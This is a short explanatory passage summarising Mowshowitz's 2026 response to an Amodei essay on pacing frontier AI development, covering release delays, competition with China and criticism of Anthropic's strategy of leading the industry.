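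Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts Amodei's answer to people who worry about China, which is that the United States has other ways to restrain the country, including three bills on chips that Amodei supports, and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. This is plausible for a single wait of two or three months. If the wait applied to every new model, the delays could total six to nine months over three generations, though companies would lose less time than that if they used older models to continue research during each wait.

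Mowshowitz is more critical of Anthropic's wider strategy. Anthropic tries to lead the industry so that other companies will copy its safety practices, but this also pushes those companies to compete harder to build superintelligence. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's own practices woefully inadequate and thinks the company could influence others from second place.

Anthropic's six-week delay is a small example of a developer slowing down before its rivals do. It is much less than a stop, and the company can reverse it at any time, but Anthropic would lose some of its lead if competitors used those weeks to catch up. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether competitors also slow down, because companies don't normally announce when they start pretraining a model.
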